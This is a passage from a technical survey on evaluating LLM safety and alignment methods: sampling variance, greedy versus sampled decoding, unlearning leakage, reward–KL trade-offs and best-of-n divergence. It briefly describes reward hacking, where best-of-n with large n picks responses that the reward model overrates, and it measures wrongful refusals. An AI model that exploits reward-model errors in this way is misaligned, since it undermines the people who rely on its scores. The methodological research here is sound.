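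The flip rate also depends on the judge. Llama's flip rate across all 20 responses was 32% with the Llama judge and 27.3% with Claude. The two judges agreed on 89.1% of about 35,000 responses from Llama and Qwen 2.5. Counting only the responses they agreed on lowered the flip rate from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen warns against treating the whole drop as judge noise, because the filter also discards responses that really are borderline.

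### What greedy decoding misses

A harmful response that a model gives 5% of the time will usually not be its greedy response, so a greedy evaluation records a clean result. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose sampling many responses to each prompt and putting an upper limit on the probability of harm. If $S$ of $n$ independent samples are harmful, the limit is

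$$M_{\text{bin}}=B(1-\alpha;\,S+1,\,n-S)$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the $q$-th quantile of the beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. The true probability of a harmful response lies at or below this limit with confidence $1-\alpha$.

If none of the sampled responses is harmful, the upper confidence limit on the probability of a harmful response at $\alpha=0.05$ is 95% after one sample, 14% after 20 and 0.3% after 1,024. A single harmless response is therefore very weak evidence that the model rarely responds harmfully to that prompt.

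When a scorer gives a grade between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no, Scholten and colleagues take the share of samples that score above a threshold and add a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2n}$. At $n=1{,}024$ and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is 3.8 percentage points. The resulting limit is much looser than the yes-or-no limit because it holds for every threshold at once. Both limits apply only to the prompt and generation procedure that produced the samples, so a guarantee at temperature 0.7 does not hold at temperature 1.

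Scholten and colleagues drew 1,024 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from three small models, Phi-1.5, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. In the single-query examples they plot for each model, the samples are more toxic on average than the greedy response. Across the full set, they report that the models generally look robust under greedy decoding but not when judged by the upper limits. An upper limit always exceeds the observed rate, but only slightly with this many samples.

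Greedy decoding understates the rate of harmful responses when they are in the minority on most prompts, which is usual for a model with safety training. It overstates the rate where they are the majority. In the worked example, it makes A look perfect and B look worse than its samples do.

The same study also examined unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. For two unlearning methods, the mean leakage over samples matched the score from greedy decoding, but individual samples varied considerably around that mean.

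Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, examine unlearning with a score for the worst of several responses. If $S_1,\dots,S_k$ are the leakage scores of $k$ independent responses to a question, then

$$\text{leak@}k=\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{1\le j\le k}S_j\big]$$

Generating $k$ responses and taking the worst gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. They instead generate 200 responses and average over every possible subset of size $k$. With yes-or-no scores and $c$ leaking responses among $n$, this average is

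$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Two leaking responses out of 200 give a leak@1 of 1% and a leak@64 of 54%.

On a benchmark of facts about fictional authors, with temperature and top-p both at 1, leakage rose steeply with $k$. For negative preference optimisation (NPO), an established unlearning method, leakage rose from 0.206 at $k=1$ to 0.745 at $k=128$. Part of that rise isn't due to memory, because a comparison model that had never trained on the facts also rose from 0.169 to 0.622. Its score must come from lucky guesses and lenient scoring, so an unlearned model's leakage at large $k$ means little without such a baseline.

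### Why average scores may barely move

Other studies found that random sampling hardly affects safety scores. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, mostly with one response per request at temperature 0.7. They repeated the evaluation three times for 26 open-weight models and describe the effect of random sampling on compliance rates as "generally negligible". They also reran six models with greedy decoding and got results close to the main ones. They note that testing at a single fixed temperature may still miss some of a model's safety behaviour.

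This is compatible with Larsen's finding. Larsen counted requests whose label changes, while a benchmark's compliance rate averages over all requests, so most changes cancel out. Suppose a quarter of the 440 requests had a 50% chance of compliance on each run and the rest always gave the same result. Every rerun would change many labels, but the overall rate would have a standard deviation of only about 1.2 percentage points. That variation is tolerable when models differ by 20 points, as many do in SORRY-Bench, but it is too large for comparing two alignment methods that differ by two points.

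Only random variation cancels out. A change of temperature can shift scores on many prompts in the same direction, which moves the average however many prompts there are. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the generation settings of two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The models had 7 and 8 billion parameters, and their safety declined as temperature rose. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of requests on which all five sampled responses were safe fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature increased to 1.2.

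Changing top-p or top-k (which limits sampling to the $k$ most likely tokens) had little effect on safety in that experiment. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that these settings did affect leakage of the fictional-author facts. Leakage rose with $k$ when top-p was 1, even at temperature 0.2, but stayed nearly flat when top-p was 0.2, even at temperature 1.

The way top-p works explains the flat result. At a top-p of 0.2, the model can choose only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 20%, so sampling is close to greedy at any temperature. The developers' default top-p for the reasoning models is between 0.8 and 0.95, which excludes far fewer tokens. Whether this accounts for the disagreement depends on the range of values that Jiang and colleagues tried, and the tasks and scorers also differed.

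*SafeChain* covers 12 reasoning models from around the start of 2025, up to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters. Each model answered 60 harmful requests five times at its developer's recommended settings. DeepSeek-R1 gave safe responses 93.7% of the time, but all five responses were safe for only 78.3% of requests. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the two figures were 60.0% and 33.3%.

If that smaller version had a 60% chance of a safe response on every request, like model A, all five responses would be safe for only 8% of requests. The actual figure is 33.3%, so its safe responses are concentrated in certain requests, as with model B. The five safest models rank in the same order under both scores. Lower down, Sky-T1 overtakes the 32-billion-parameter version of R1 by only one request.

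In Jiang and colleagues' greedy runs, DeepSeek-R1 scored 84.7%, lower than in the sampled runs. The greedy runs used all 310 benchmark requests and the sampled runs used a subset of 60, so the difference in requests could explain the gap. Larsen leaves open whether the flips seen in models with 7 to 12 billion parameters also occur in much larger models. The 2025 results suggest that at least some of those larger models still vary from sample to sample, but they don't isolate the effect of temperature at that size.

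### When the ranking of methods changes

A generation setting that raises every method's score by the same amount doesn't affect the comparison between methods. An interaction occurs when a setting changes some methods' scores more than others, which changes the gap between them. A reversal is an interaction large enough to change which method scores higher.

In the unlearning results, generation settings change the scores a lot but rarely change the order of the methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues state that the ranking stays the same across almost all their benchmarks as temperature, top-p and $k$ change, and that greedy decoding gives the same ranking. Their scores include some exceptions. On the fictional-author facts, the method LoUK leaks less than BLUR-NPO at $k=64$ (0.480 against 0.496) but more at $k=128$ (0.602 against 0.552). On a benchmark of news articles, their own method, RULE-NPO,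 leaks slightly more than BLUR-NPO with one response and less with two. In both cases, the two methods had similar scores before the order reversed.

For alignment methods applied to the same model, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, ran an unusually direct test. They started from a copy of LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. They then trained it further with each of four methods:

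- PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that uses a reward model
- DPO
- KTO, which learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable
- ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary SFT

The comparison also included best-of-16 on the SFT model, with the same reward model as PPO. Each method was tested at temperatures of 0.1 and 1, and Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses. The table shows the results on 700 harmful and 805 harmless requests from datasets not used in training.

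| Method | Harmful requests answered, T = 0.1 | T = 1 | Harmless requests refused, T = 0.1 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.9% | 58.1% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| DPO | 12.6% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| PPO | 18.0% | 17.9% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| KTO | 31.2% | 28.6% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| ORPO | 39.0% | 41.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| Best-of-16 | 54.0% | 45.3% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

On harmful requests, the six methods rank in the same order at both temperatures. If we look only at safety, temperature seems to matter little here, except for best-of-16.

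Raising the temperature can change how two methods compare by increasing one method's wrongful refusals. At temperature 0.1, PPO answers more harmful requests than DPO but refuses fewer harmless ones, so both are on the Pareto front. At temperature 1, PPO's safety score is almost the same, but its wrongful refusals rise from about 7 requests to about 42. DPO is then better on both measures, so PPO is no longer on the Pareto front.

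This rise may be specific to one set of prompts. PPO's wrongful refusals rose from 0% to 0.9% on a second unfamiliar set and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% on prompts like those in its training data. Janiak and colleagues report no error bars for these rates and no repeated training runs. Even so, the example shows why a comparison of trade-offs needs to check how temperature affects helpfulness as well as safety.

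Best-of-16 improves safety more at temperature 1 than at 0.1 because its candidates vary more. At 0.1 they are nearly alike, so picking the one the reward model scores highest makes little difference, and the share of harmful requests answered is only 3.9 percentage points lower than with SFT. At temperature 1 the reduction is 12.8 points, even though the underlying SFT model is no safer than at 0.1. The same pattern appears on the other two sets of harmful requests.

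On the set closest to the training data, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 changes which method answers fewer harmful requests. Best-of-16's rate falls from 13.3% to 8.0%, while ORPO's rises from 7.4% to 8.5%. Best-of-16's half-point lead at temperature 1 is too small to mean much. The 6.4-point change in the gap between the methods is better evidence that the comparison depends on temperature.

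Temperature also affected factuality and conciseness. Janiak and colleagues report that on unfamiliar prompts, KTO was the most factual method at low temperature, while DPO gave more factual answers at high temperature. On one test set, the higher temperature lowered conciseness scores by 9.8 points for best-of-16 and 6.1 points for KTO.

We can also judge the size of these effects by comparing them with the effects of other changes to an experiment. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared their method, RPO, with five others at temperature 0 and put experiments at other temperatures in an appendix. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the paired version of RPO had the highest win rate with all three base models. The order of the other methods was less stable. KTO had a higher win rate than DPO on LLaMA2-13B (71.5% to 63.3%) but a lower one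 on Mistral-7B (61.1% to 72.3%). Changing the base model thus reversed a sizeable gap while the temperature stayed the same.

Papers may also leave out the system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's request. Xie and colleagues tested its effect in SORRY-Bench. Without a system prompt, Llama-3-8B complied with 22% of unsafe requests and Gemma-7B with 18%. With a prompt that told the model to be helpful, the rates were 11% and 15%, so Llama became the safer model. The models differed by only four points in each case, on 440 requests, but Llama's rate halved, a far larger change than usually occurred across three runs at a fixed setting.

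## Matching methods on divergence or computing cost

An experimenter can leave each method's generation procedure unchanged and compare the methods at the same distance from the original model, or at the same amount of computation, such as the number of responses generated. This is an alternative to giving every method the same temperature.

### Reward–KL curves

Most alignment methods have a setting for how strongly they pursue the reward, such as β in KL-penalised training, the guidance exponent in GenARM or the number of candidates in best-of-n. To draw a reward–KL curve, an experimenter runs the method at several values of that setting and plots average reward against the divergence from the reference model:

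$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The usual estimate samples responses from the method and averages the difference between the two log-probabilities. All logarithms here are natural.

The curves let us compare methods at equal divergence from the reference policy, even when their settings have nothing in common. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prefer the method that gets more reward at every divergence. The policy with the highest reward within a given divergence limit is the reference policy multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaled, with β chosen so that the divergence equals the limit. Yang and colleagues also prove that if a method stays within the same limit and its reward falls short of the highest by ε, its divergence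 from that policy is at most ε/β.

Divergence matters because a reward model measures only part of what people want from a model. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, treat a small divergence as a sign that the model has largely kept its other abilities. Divergence also limits how much the reward can improve. For a reward between 0 and $R_{\max}$, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound the improvement by $R_{\max}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. If the reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, a policy with a divergence of 0.02 can raise the share of safe responses by at most 10 percentage points.

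The budget includes the generation procedure only if π is the distribution of the text that users receive. Greedy decoding puts all its probability on one response, so its divergence is minus the log of the probability that the reference model gives that response. For a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, that is about 22. The divergence of best-of-16 never exceeds 1.84, as shown below. A model with no alignment training can therefore use far more of the budget than best-of-16 just by decoding greedily. Measuring the policy before decoding avoids this, but then the budget covers only the training.

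### One front for each budget

With two rewards, each divergence budget has its own safety–helpfulness front. For a budget Δ, the attainable outcomes are

$$\big\{(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{help}}],\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\text{safe}}]) : D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\Delta\big\}$$

A larger budget allows every policy that a smaller one does, so the fronts are nested. The best possible front also never curves inward. If two policies are within the budget, choosing between them at random for each response is too, and it gives a weighted average of their rewards. Maximizing weighted sums of the rewards can therefore find the whole ideal front, although the front a real method reaches may curve inward.

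Changing only the preference vector usually changes a method's divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model complies with a request 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and that complying earns 1 for helpfulness and refusing earns 1 for safety. At β = 0.5, the best policy with all the weight on helpfulness complies 97% of the time and has a divergence of 0.12. With all the weight on safety, it complies 35% of the time and has a divergence of 0.47. At equal weights, the two responses earn the same reward, so the best policy is the reference model itself and the divergence is 0.

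To draw fronts at equal divergence, an experimenter has to vary both the preference vector and the strength, then interpolate to the chosen divergence. Eleven preference vectors at five strengths would take 55 runs per method. This procedure extends the single-reward curves and is not an established protocol.

### Value-filtered decoding and its baselines

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026), for example, sweeps each method's own setting. Its method estimates, for each candidate token, the probability $V$ that the finished response will be safe. It rejects tokens with $V$ below a threshold $c$ and samples from the rest in their original proportions. The experimenter chooses a target rate of unnecessary interventions, α, and calibrates $c$ to that rate on responses already known to be safe.

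They compared it with three other ways of using a safety estimate. Controlled decoding multiplies each token's probability by $\exp(\lambda V)$. ARGS adds a multiple of $V$ to the probability and picks the token with the highest total. CARDS uses rejection and resampling to target the same kind of distribution as controlled decoding. They ran each method at five values of its own setting, with 500 prompts per value. All four used the same safety estimator, so a better estimator can't explain the differences between them.

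Value filtering was clearly ahead of the baselines on the trade-off between safety and similarity to the base model's response. Its advantage was smaller on the trade-off between safety and helpfulness, where Einbinder and colleagues describe it as comparable to the baselines and better in some cases.

The distance in these plots is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of two responses, one from the method and one from the base model, not KL divergence. Two independent samples from the same model would not usually match perfectly, so the measure includes some sampling variation.

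KL divergence would have been fairly easy to report for value filtering. If the accepted tokens have a total probability of $Z$ at a step, filtering adds $\log(1/Z)$ to the divergence at that step. Rejecting a fifth of the probability at each of ten steps gives a total of about 2.2. In practice, the algorithm tries a limited number of candidates and falls back on the safest if they all fail, so this total would be approximate.

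A second experiment in the paper shows how weak matching can make a comparison misleading. Einbinder and colleagues added noise to the safety estimates and compared value filtering with controlled decoding at settings chosen to imply similar thresholds. Value filtering was safer in 14 of 15 comparisons, which they interpret as robustness to noise. But controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest setting in its sweep, while value filtering ran at intermediate settings on two datasets and its strongest on the third.

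| Dataset | Value filtering, no noise | Most noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

Value filtering was already safer than controlled decoding without noise. The highest noise level lowered value filtering's safety by 6 points on PKU-SafeRLHF and left controlled decoding's unchanged. Standard errors were about 2 points, so the table is good evidence that value filtering was safer at these settings but poor evidence that it was more robust to noise.

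### The divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n, researchers usually take the divergence from a formula:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{KL}}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16. Its derivation ranks every possible response by reward and assigns each a position $u$, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If each response has negligible probability, $u$ is uniformly distributed under the reference model. The best of n draws then has density $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density gives the formula.

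Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound. When responses can repeat, many values of $u$ correspond to the same text. Merging them discards some of the difference between the two distributions, so it can't increase the divergence.

The formula can overstate the divergence by any amount. In the simplest example, the reference model gives two responses with equal probability and the reward model scores one higher. Best-of-n returns the lower-scoring response only if all n draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The divergence therefore stays below log 2, or 0.69, for every n, while the formula's value keeps growing and reaches 5.9 at n = 1,000.

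The formula is accurate when the returned response is so improbable that n draws would hardly ever repeat it, as is normal for long answers. It fails on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where Beirami and colleagues found it loose even at n ≈ 20. It may also fail on safety prompts if a model nearly always gives the same short refusal.

Their proposed estimator uses the probability ε that the reference model gives to the returned response:

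$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the two-response example, the true divergence at n = 4 is 0.46, while the estimator gives 0.50 and the old formula gives 0.64. At n = 16, the estimator and the true value are both 0.69. The estimator never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. Single estimates can vary a lot when a rare response has a very high reward, so the experimenter should average many of them.

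Both calculations give the distance from the distribution that produced the candidates. If best-of-n samples its candidates at temperature 0.5, neither calculation includes the distance between the model at temperature 0.5 and the same model at temperature 1.

### Equal divergence, unequal harm

Two methods can have the same divergence and nearly the same win rate but very different rates of harm. Another example from Beirami and colleagues has three responses, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 from worst to best. Suppose the worst is a harmful answer, the middle one a refusal and the best a safe and helpful reply. The table compares best-of-4 with the policy that has the highest win rate at the same divergence. The win rate compares each method with one response from the reference model, counting ties as half a win.

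| Policy | Divergence | Win rate | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.45 | 71.7% | 0.8% |
| Highest win rate at this divergence | 0.45 | 72.4% | 4.1% |

(These numbers follow the paper's definition of win rate. The calibrated rewards it prints for this example do not.)

Best-of-4 almost never returns the worst response. The other policy gets its win rate by giving the best response a higher probability, and it produces five times as many harmful answers. A reward–KL curve would show the two methods as almost equal.

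The divergence formula would distort the comparison further. It gives best-of-4 a divergence of 0.64, and the highest possible win rate at that divergence is about 76.5%, so best-of-4 would appear to trail by almost 5 points when it actually trails by less than 1.

Averaging divergence over prompts can also hide differences between methods. One method might greatly change a model's answers to harmful prompts and leave the rest alone, while another changes every answer slightly. Their average divergence could be equal even though the second method hardly makes the model safer. Reporting divergence separately for harmful and harmless prompts would reveal this difference.

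### When the best policy depends on the procedure

Even with the divergence held equal, the best policy to train depends on how people will generate text from it. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, run the trained model and the base model through the same generation procedure $\mathcal{T}$ and call the share of wins for the trained model its inference-time win rate, $W^{\mathcal{T}}$. Training then aims to maximise

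$$W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}})-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The best policy has the usual form, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\mathcal{R}/\beta)$, but a transformed reward $\mathcal{R}$ replaces the original reward. For each response, $\mathcal{R}$ measures how fast the win rate would rise if the policy gave that response more probability, which depends on the procedure.

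With one ordinary sample, $\mathcal{R}$ is $u$, the share of the base model's responses that this response beats. For best-of-4, Balashankar and colleagues found the best transformation numerically, and $e^{10u}$ did almost as well. Moving from a response that beats 50% of the base model's responses to one that beats 90% multiplies $u$ by 1.8 and $e^{10u}$ by about 55. Best-of-4 discards the weaker candidates, so a policy meant for it gains more from excellent responses than from reliably decent ones.

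Therefore, no ranking of all possible policies can hold under every generation procedure. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy for single samples and $\pi_4$ the best for best-of-4, with the same β. If the two policies differ, $\pi_1$ achieves a higher objective value with single samples, and $\pi_4$ achieves a higher value under best-of-4. A better experiment would not remove this reversal. Other pairs of methods can keep the same order under every procedure, for instance when one method is poor, but each such claim needs its own evidence.

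Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google language model, with the $e^{10u}$ transformation and compared it with four existing methods, each at several values of β. They used a reward model built on the larger PaLM-2 M as the judge. Under best-of-4, the gains over the best existing method were modest, with win rates up to 3% higher on helpfulness and up to 8% higher on summarisation.

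Part of the helpfulness gain may be unrelated to best-of-4. To calculate $u$, the method scores 100 responses from the base model to each training prompt, which puts rewards from different prompts on a common scale. That step alone improved the ordinary single-sample trade-off on helpfulness. On summarisation it only matched existing methods, so the 8% gain there is better evidence that fitting training to the procedure helps.

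The best transformation also changed with n. On helpfulness, $e^{5u}$ did better under best-of-2 and $e^{10u}$ under best-of-4. Both still beat the existing methods at n = 2, 4 and 32, so a policy trained for one value of n kept its advantage at other values.

### Two verdicts on best-of-n

The comparison also depends on which performance measure is plotted against the budget. Two recent analyses reach different conclusions about best-of-n partly because one uses expected reward and the other uses win rate. Both assume that the reward model only approximates a true reward, and both measure computation by the number of responses sampled and scored.

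In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues judge a method by how far its expected true reward falls short of a good comparison policy's. The reward model's error, $\varepsilon^2$, is its average squared difference from the true reward over the base model's responses. The coverage, $C$, is large when the base model rarely writes the responses that the comparison policy favours. In the worst case, no method can bring the shortfall below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. With $C=16$ and a typical reward error of $\varepsilon=0.1$, this lower bound is 0.1.

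Best-of-n can attain the best possible guarantee if n is well chosen and the base model assigns a reasonable probability to every response the comparison policy might write. Under weaker and more realistic conditions, it can't. When n is too large, best-of-n picks responses that the reward model overrates, which is known as reward hacking. Huang and colleagues show this on a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rises with n and then falls. With their alternative algorithm, accuracy levels off without falling.

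Adam Block also co-wrote the second analysis, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). It judges methods by win rate and measures the reward model's error by how often the model ranks two responses differently from the true reward. By these standards, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal in both quality and number of samples, while the earlier alternative can be arbitrarily worse than a new variant the paper proposes. The paper also points out that tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the alternative in the 2025 experiments, either in quality or in number of samples.

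The two verdicts are compatible because expected reward depends on the size of each mistake and win rate does not. Suppose one method's response is better by 1 point on 90 prompts and worse by 20 points on 10. It wins 90% of the comparisons, but its average reward is 1.1 points lower. If those ten responses are dangerous, the win rate is misleading about safety. Win rate is easier to defend for helpfulness, because reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses, and the size of the models' scores may mean little.

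With a yes-or-no score, expected reward and win rate against a fixed reference give the same ranking, and Huang and colleagues also find tuned best-of-n optimal in that case. The disagreement therefore matters more for comparisons that grade how severe a harm is than for those that only count unsafe responses.

Both analyses find that best-of-n can get worse when n is too large, so its score at one arbitrary n is weak evidence of how well the method works. Another remedy is soft best-of-n, which selects less strictly by picking a candidate at random, with higher-reward candidates more likely to be picked. Aminian and colleagues find that this reduces reward hacking, especially when the reward model is poor. Soft best-of-n has two strength settings, n and the sharpness of the selection, so a fair sweep has to vary both.

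### Matching on computing cost

Researchers can measure computing cost by the amount of training, the number of reward-model calls, the number of tokens processed, or the time a user waits. Methods matched on one of these measures can still differ greatly on the others.

Karmakar and colleagues describe the baselines for Swiss-Knife as "compute-matched at 7 samples". Swiss-Knife generates seven candidates at every step of a response and scores each with three adapters, one per objective. Best-of-7 generates seven whole responses. MOD doesn't choose among candidates, so it is unclear what seven samples would mean for it.

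Swiss-Knife's reported speed was 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 4.05 for ARGS, 8.08 for MOD and 24.5 for the unmodified model. Swiss-Knife had the best balance of quality, safety and honesty (0.797, against 0.750 for the unmodified model), but it took more than 11 times as long per token as the unmodified model. Best-of-n might not have matched that score even with the same amount of time. At n = 7 it scored 0.742, slightly below the unmodified model, so its reward signal may have limited it more than the number of candidates did.

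Counting samples also leaves out the reward models. A rough measure of the work is the number of tokens each model processes times its number of parameters. For best-of-n with a base model of size $P_0$, reward models of sizes $P_1,\dots,P_k$ and responses of length $L$, this is

$$nL\,(P_0+P_1+\dots+P_k)$$

With two reward models as large as the base model, best-of-7 takes about 21 times the computation of one ordinary response. Smaller reward models reduce this, as they did in PARM's timings. A reward model can score a finished response in one pass, so waiting time grows less than computation.

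The length of the text being compared also matters. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best candidate block by block generally reaches reward–KL trade-offs similar to those from choosing among whole responses, with n about one-tenth as large. Two methods at n = 8 may therefore differ greatly in how strongly they select.

Training happens once, so the compute it adds per request depends on how much people use the model. Suppose training uses as much compute as generating a million responses, and best-of-16 generates 15 extra responses per request. Ignoring the compute needed to run best-of-16's reward models, training uses less compute in total after about 67,000 requests. A comparison that counts only generation favours trained models, and one that spreads all the training compute over a small test set favours best-of-n.

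Whether methods are matched on divergence or on compute can also decide which has the higher win rate. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with rewind-and-repeat, which draws one response at a time and stops at the first whose reward reaches a threshold. When no single response has an appreciable probability, best-of-n has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ against the reference model. If rewind-and-repeat takes $M$ draws on average, its win rate is $1-1/(2M)$ and its divergence is $\log M$.

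| Matched on | Best-of-4 | Rewind-and-repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence of 0.64 | 80.0% | 73.5% |
| Four draws on average | 80.0% | 87.5% |

With four draws on average, rewind-and-repeat has a divergence of 1.39, more than twice that of best-of-4. It therefore uses computing more efficiently but divergence less efficiently. Waiting time may also change which method is preferable, because best-of-4 can generate its four candidates in parallel, while rewind-and-repeat as described generates them one after another and would need more than 12 draws for about 3% of requests.

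## Scoring methods without generating new text

An experimenter can also compare alignment methods on existing responses. One way is to check which of two stored responses each policy makes more probable. Another is to reweight a pool of scored responses to estimate how a policy's own responses would score. The choice of stored responses affects the results of both methods.

### Ranking accuracy and implied-reward accuracy

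Suppose a dataset holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. A model ranks the pair correctly if

$$\pi(y_w\mid x)\ \ge\ \pi(y_l\mid x)$$

A model's ranking accuracy is the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Calculating it takes one pass of the model over each response, which gives all the token probabilities at once.

Length affects the result because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each give about 0.001, while forty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about 0.0001. The short response ranks higher, even though every token of the long one was more probable. Length normalisation compares the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead (0.5 and 0.8), which reverses the order. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference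 Rankings*, report both versions but warn that it is unclear how to sample from length-normalised probabilities, so the normalised version may not describe any policy that people can run. The choice could matter a lot for safety data because refusals are often short, so raw probabilities may make a model look safer and less helpful than it is.

Preference training also implies a reward for each response. With DPO, the reward is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which measures how much training has raised the response's probability relative to the reference model. Implied-reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred response has the higher implied reward.

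The two accuracies can differ on the same pair. Suppose the reference model gives a refusal a log-probability of −50 and a harmful answer −40, and training changes these to −48 and −46. The implied reward is correct because the refusal has gained 2 and the harmful answer has lost 6, but the ranking is wrong because the harmful answer is still about seven times as probable as the refusal.

Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice than implied-reward accuracy, because people sample from the policy and not from its ratio to the reference model. Implied-reward accuracy is still useful for checking what training changed if the methods share a reference model.

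### One accuracy per objective

If each stored pair has one label for the safer response and another for the more helpful one, the experimenter can calculate a model's ranking accuracy separately for safety and helpfulness. Repeating the calculation at several preference vectors gives a trade-off curve without sampling. This takes little compute for MOD and GenARM, because their component models' predictions on fixed text do not depend on the preference vector. The experimenter can run each component model once and recombine the predictions for every vector.

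These curves have an odd property, however. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the two labels conflict. Let $a$ be the share of the other pairs that the model ranks correctly, and $h$ the share of conflicting pairs on which it favours the more helpful response. Then

$$R_{\text{help}}=(1-c)a+ch,\qquad R_{\text{safe}}=(1-c)a+c(1-h)$$

The two accuracies sum to $2(1-c)a+c$, which does not depend on $h$, so the curve is a straight line if the preference vector changes only $h$. With $c=0.4$ and $a=0.9$, the line runs from (0.94, 0.54) to (0.54, 0.94). A method can move the line outward only by raising $a$.

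The curve therefore cannot show whether a method resolves conflicts sensibly. A model that refuses dangerous requests and helps with mildly doubtful ones can get the same two accuracies as a model that does the reverse. Weighting each pair by the severity of the harm would help, if the dataset records severity. Reporting $a$ and $h$ directly would also be clearer than computing a hypervolume. This kind of curve is a proposal, and the measurements of ranking accuracy below do not separate safety from helpfulness.

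### Measured accuracies and win rates

Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets. They examined four models (Zephyr-7B-DPO, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, Gemma-7B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat) more closely on a dataset with several human ratings per pair. The models' raw ranking accuracy was 40% to 42%, and their length-normalised accuracy was 53% to 54%. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which probably explains much of the difference.

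They also worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a proportion $q$ of raters prefer $y_w$, the ideal policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When 80% of raters agree, the last factor is 4 at β = 1 and about a million at β = 0.1. If the reference model favours the worse response by 100 to 1, the wrong ranking would remain at β = 1 but be corrected at β = 0.1. Over the range of β tested, the median ideal accuracies were 93% to 99% on raw probabilities and 73% to 98% after length normalisation. The actual models fell short of these medians by 19 to 59 percentage points.

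DPO training can make the implied reward correct for a pair of responses without correcting the model's ranking of them. The loss on every pair starts at log 2, or 0.69, and the implied reward is correct at any lower loss. But Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability higher by $c_{\text{ref}}$, correcting the ranking requires the loss to fall to $-\log\sigma(\beta c_{\text{ref}})$ or below, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. With β = 0.1 and $c_{\text{ref}}=20$, that threshold is 0.13. Over 200 tokens, a difference of 20 means only about 10% more probability per token, so a small per-token error in the reference model can be hard to correct.

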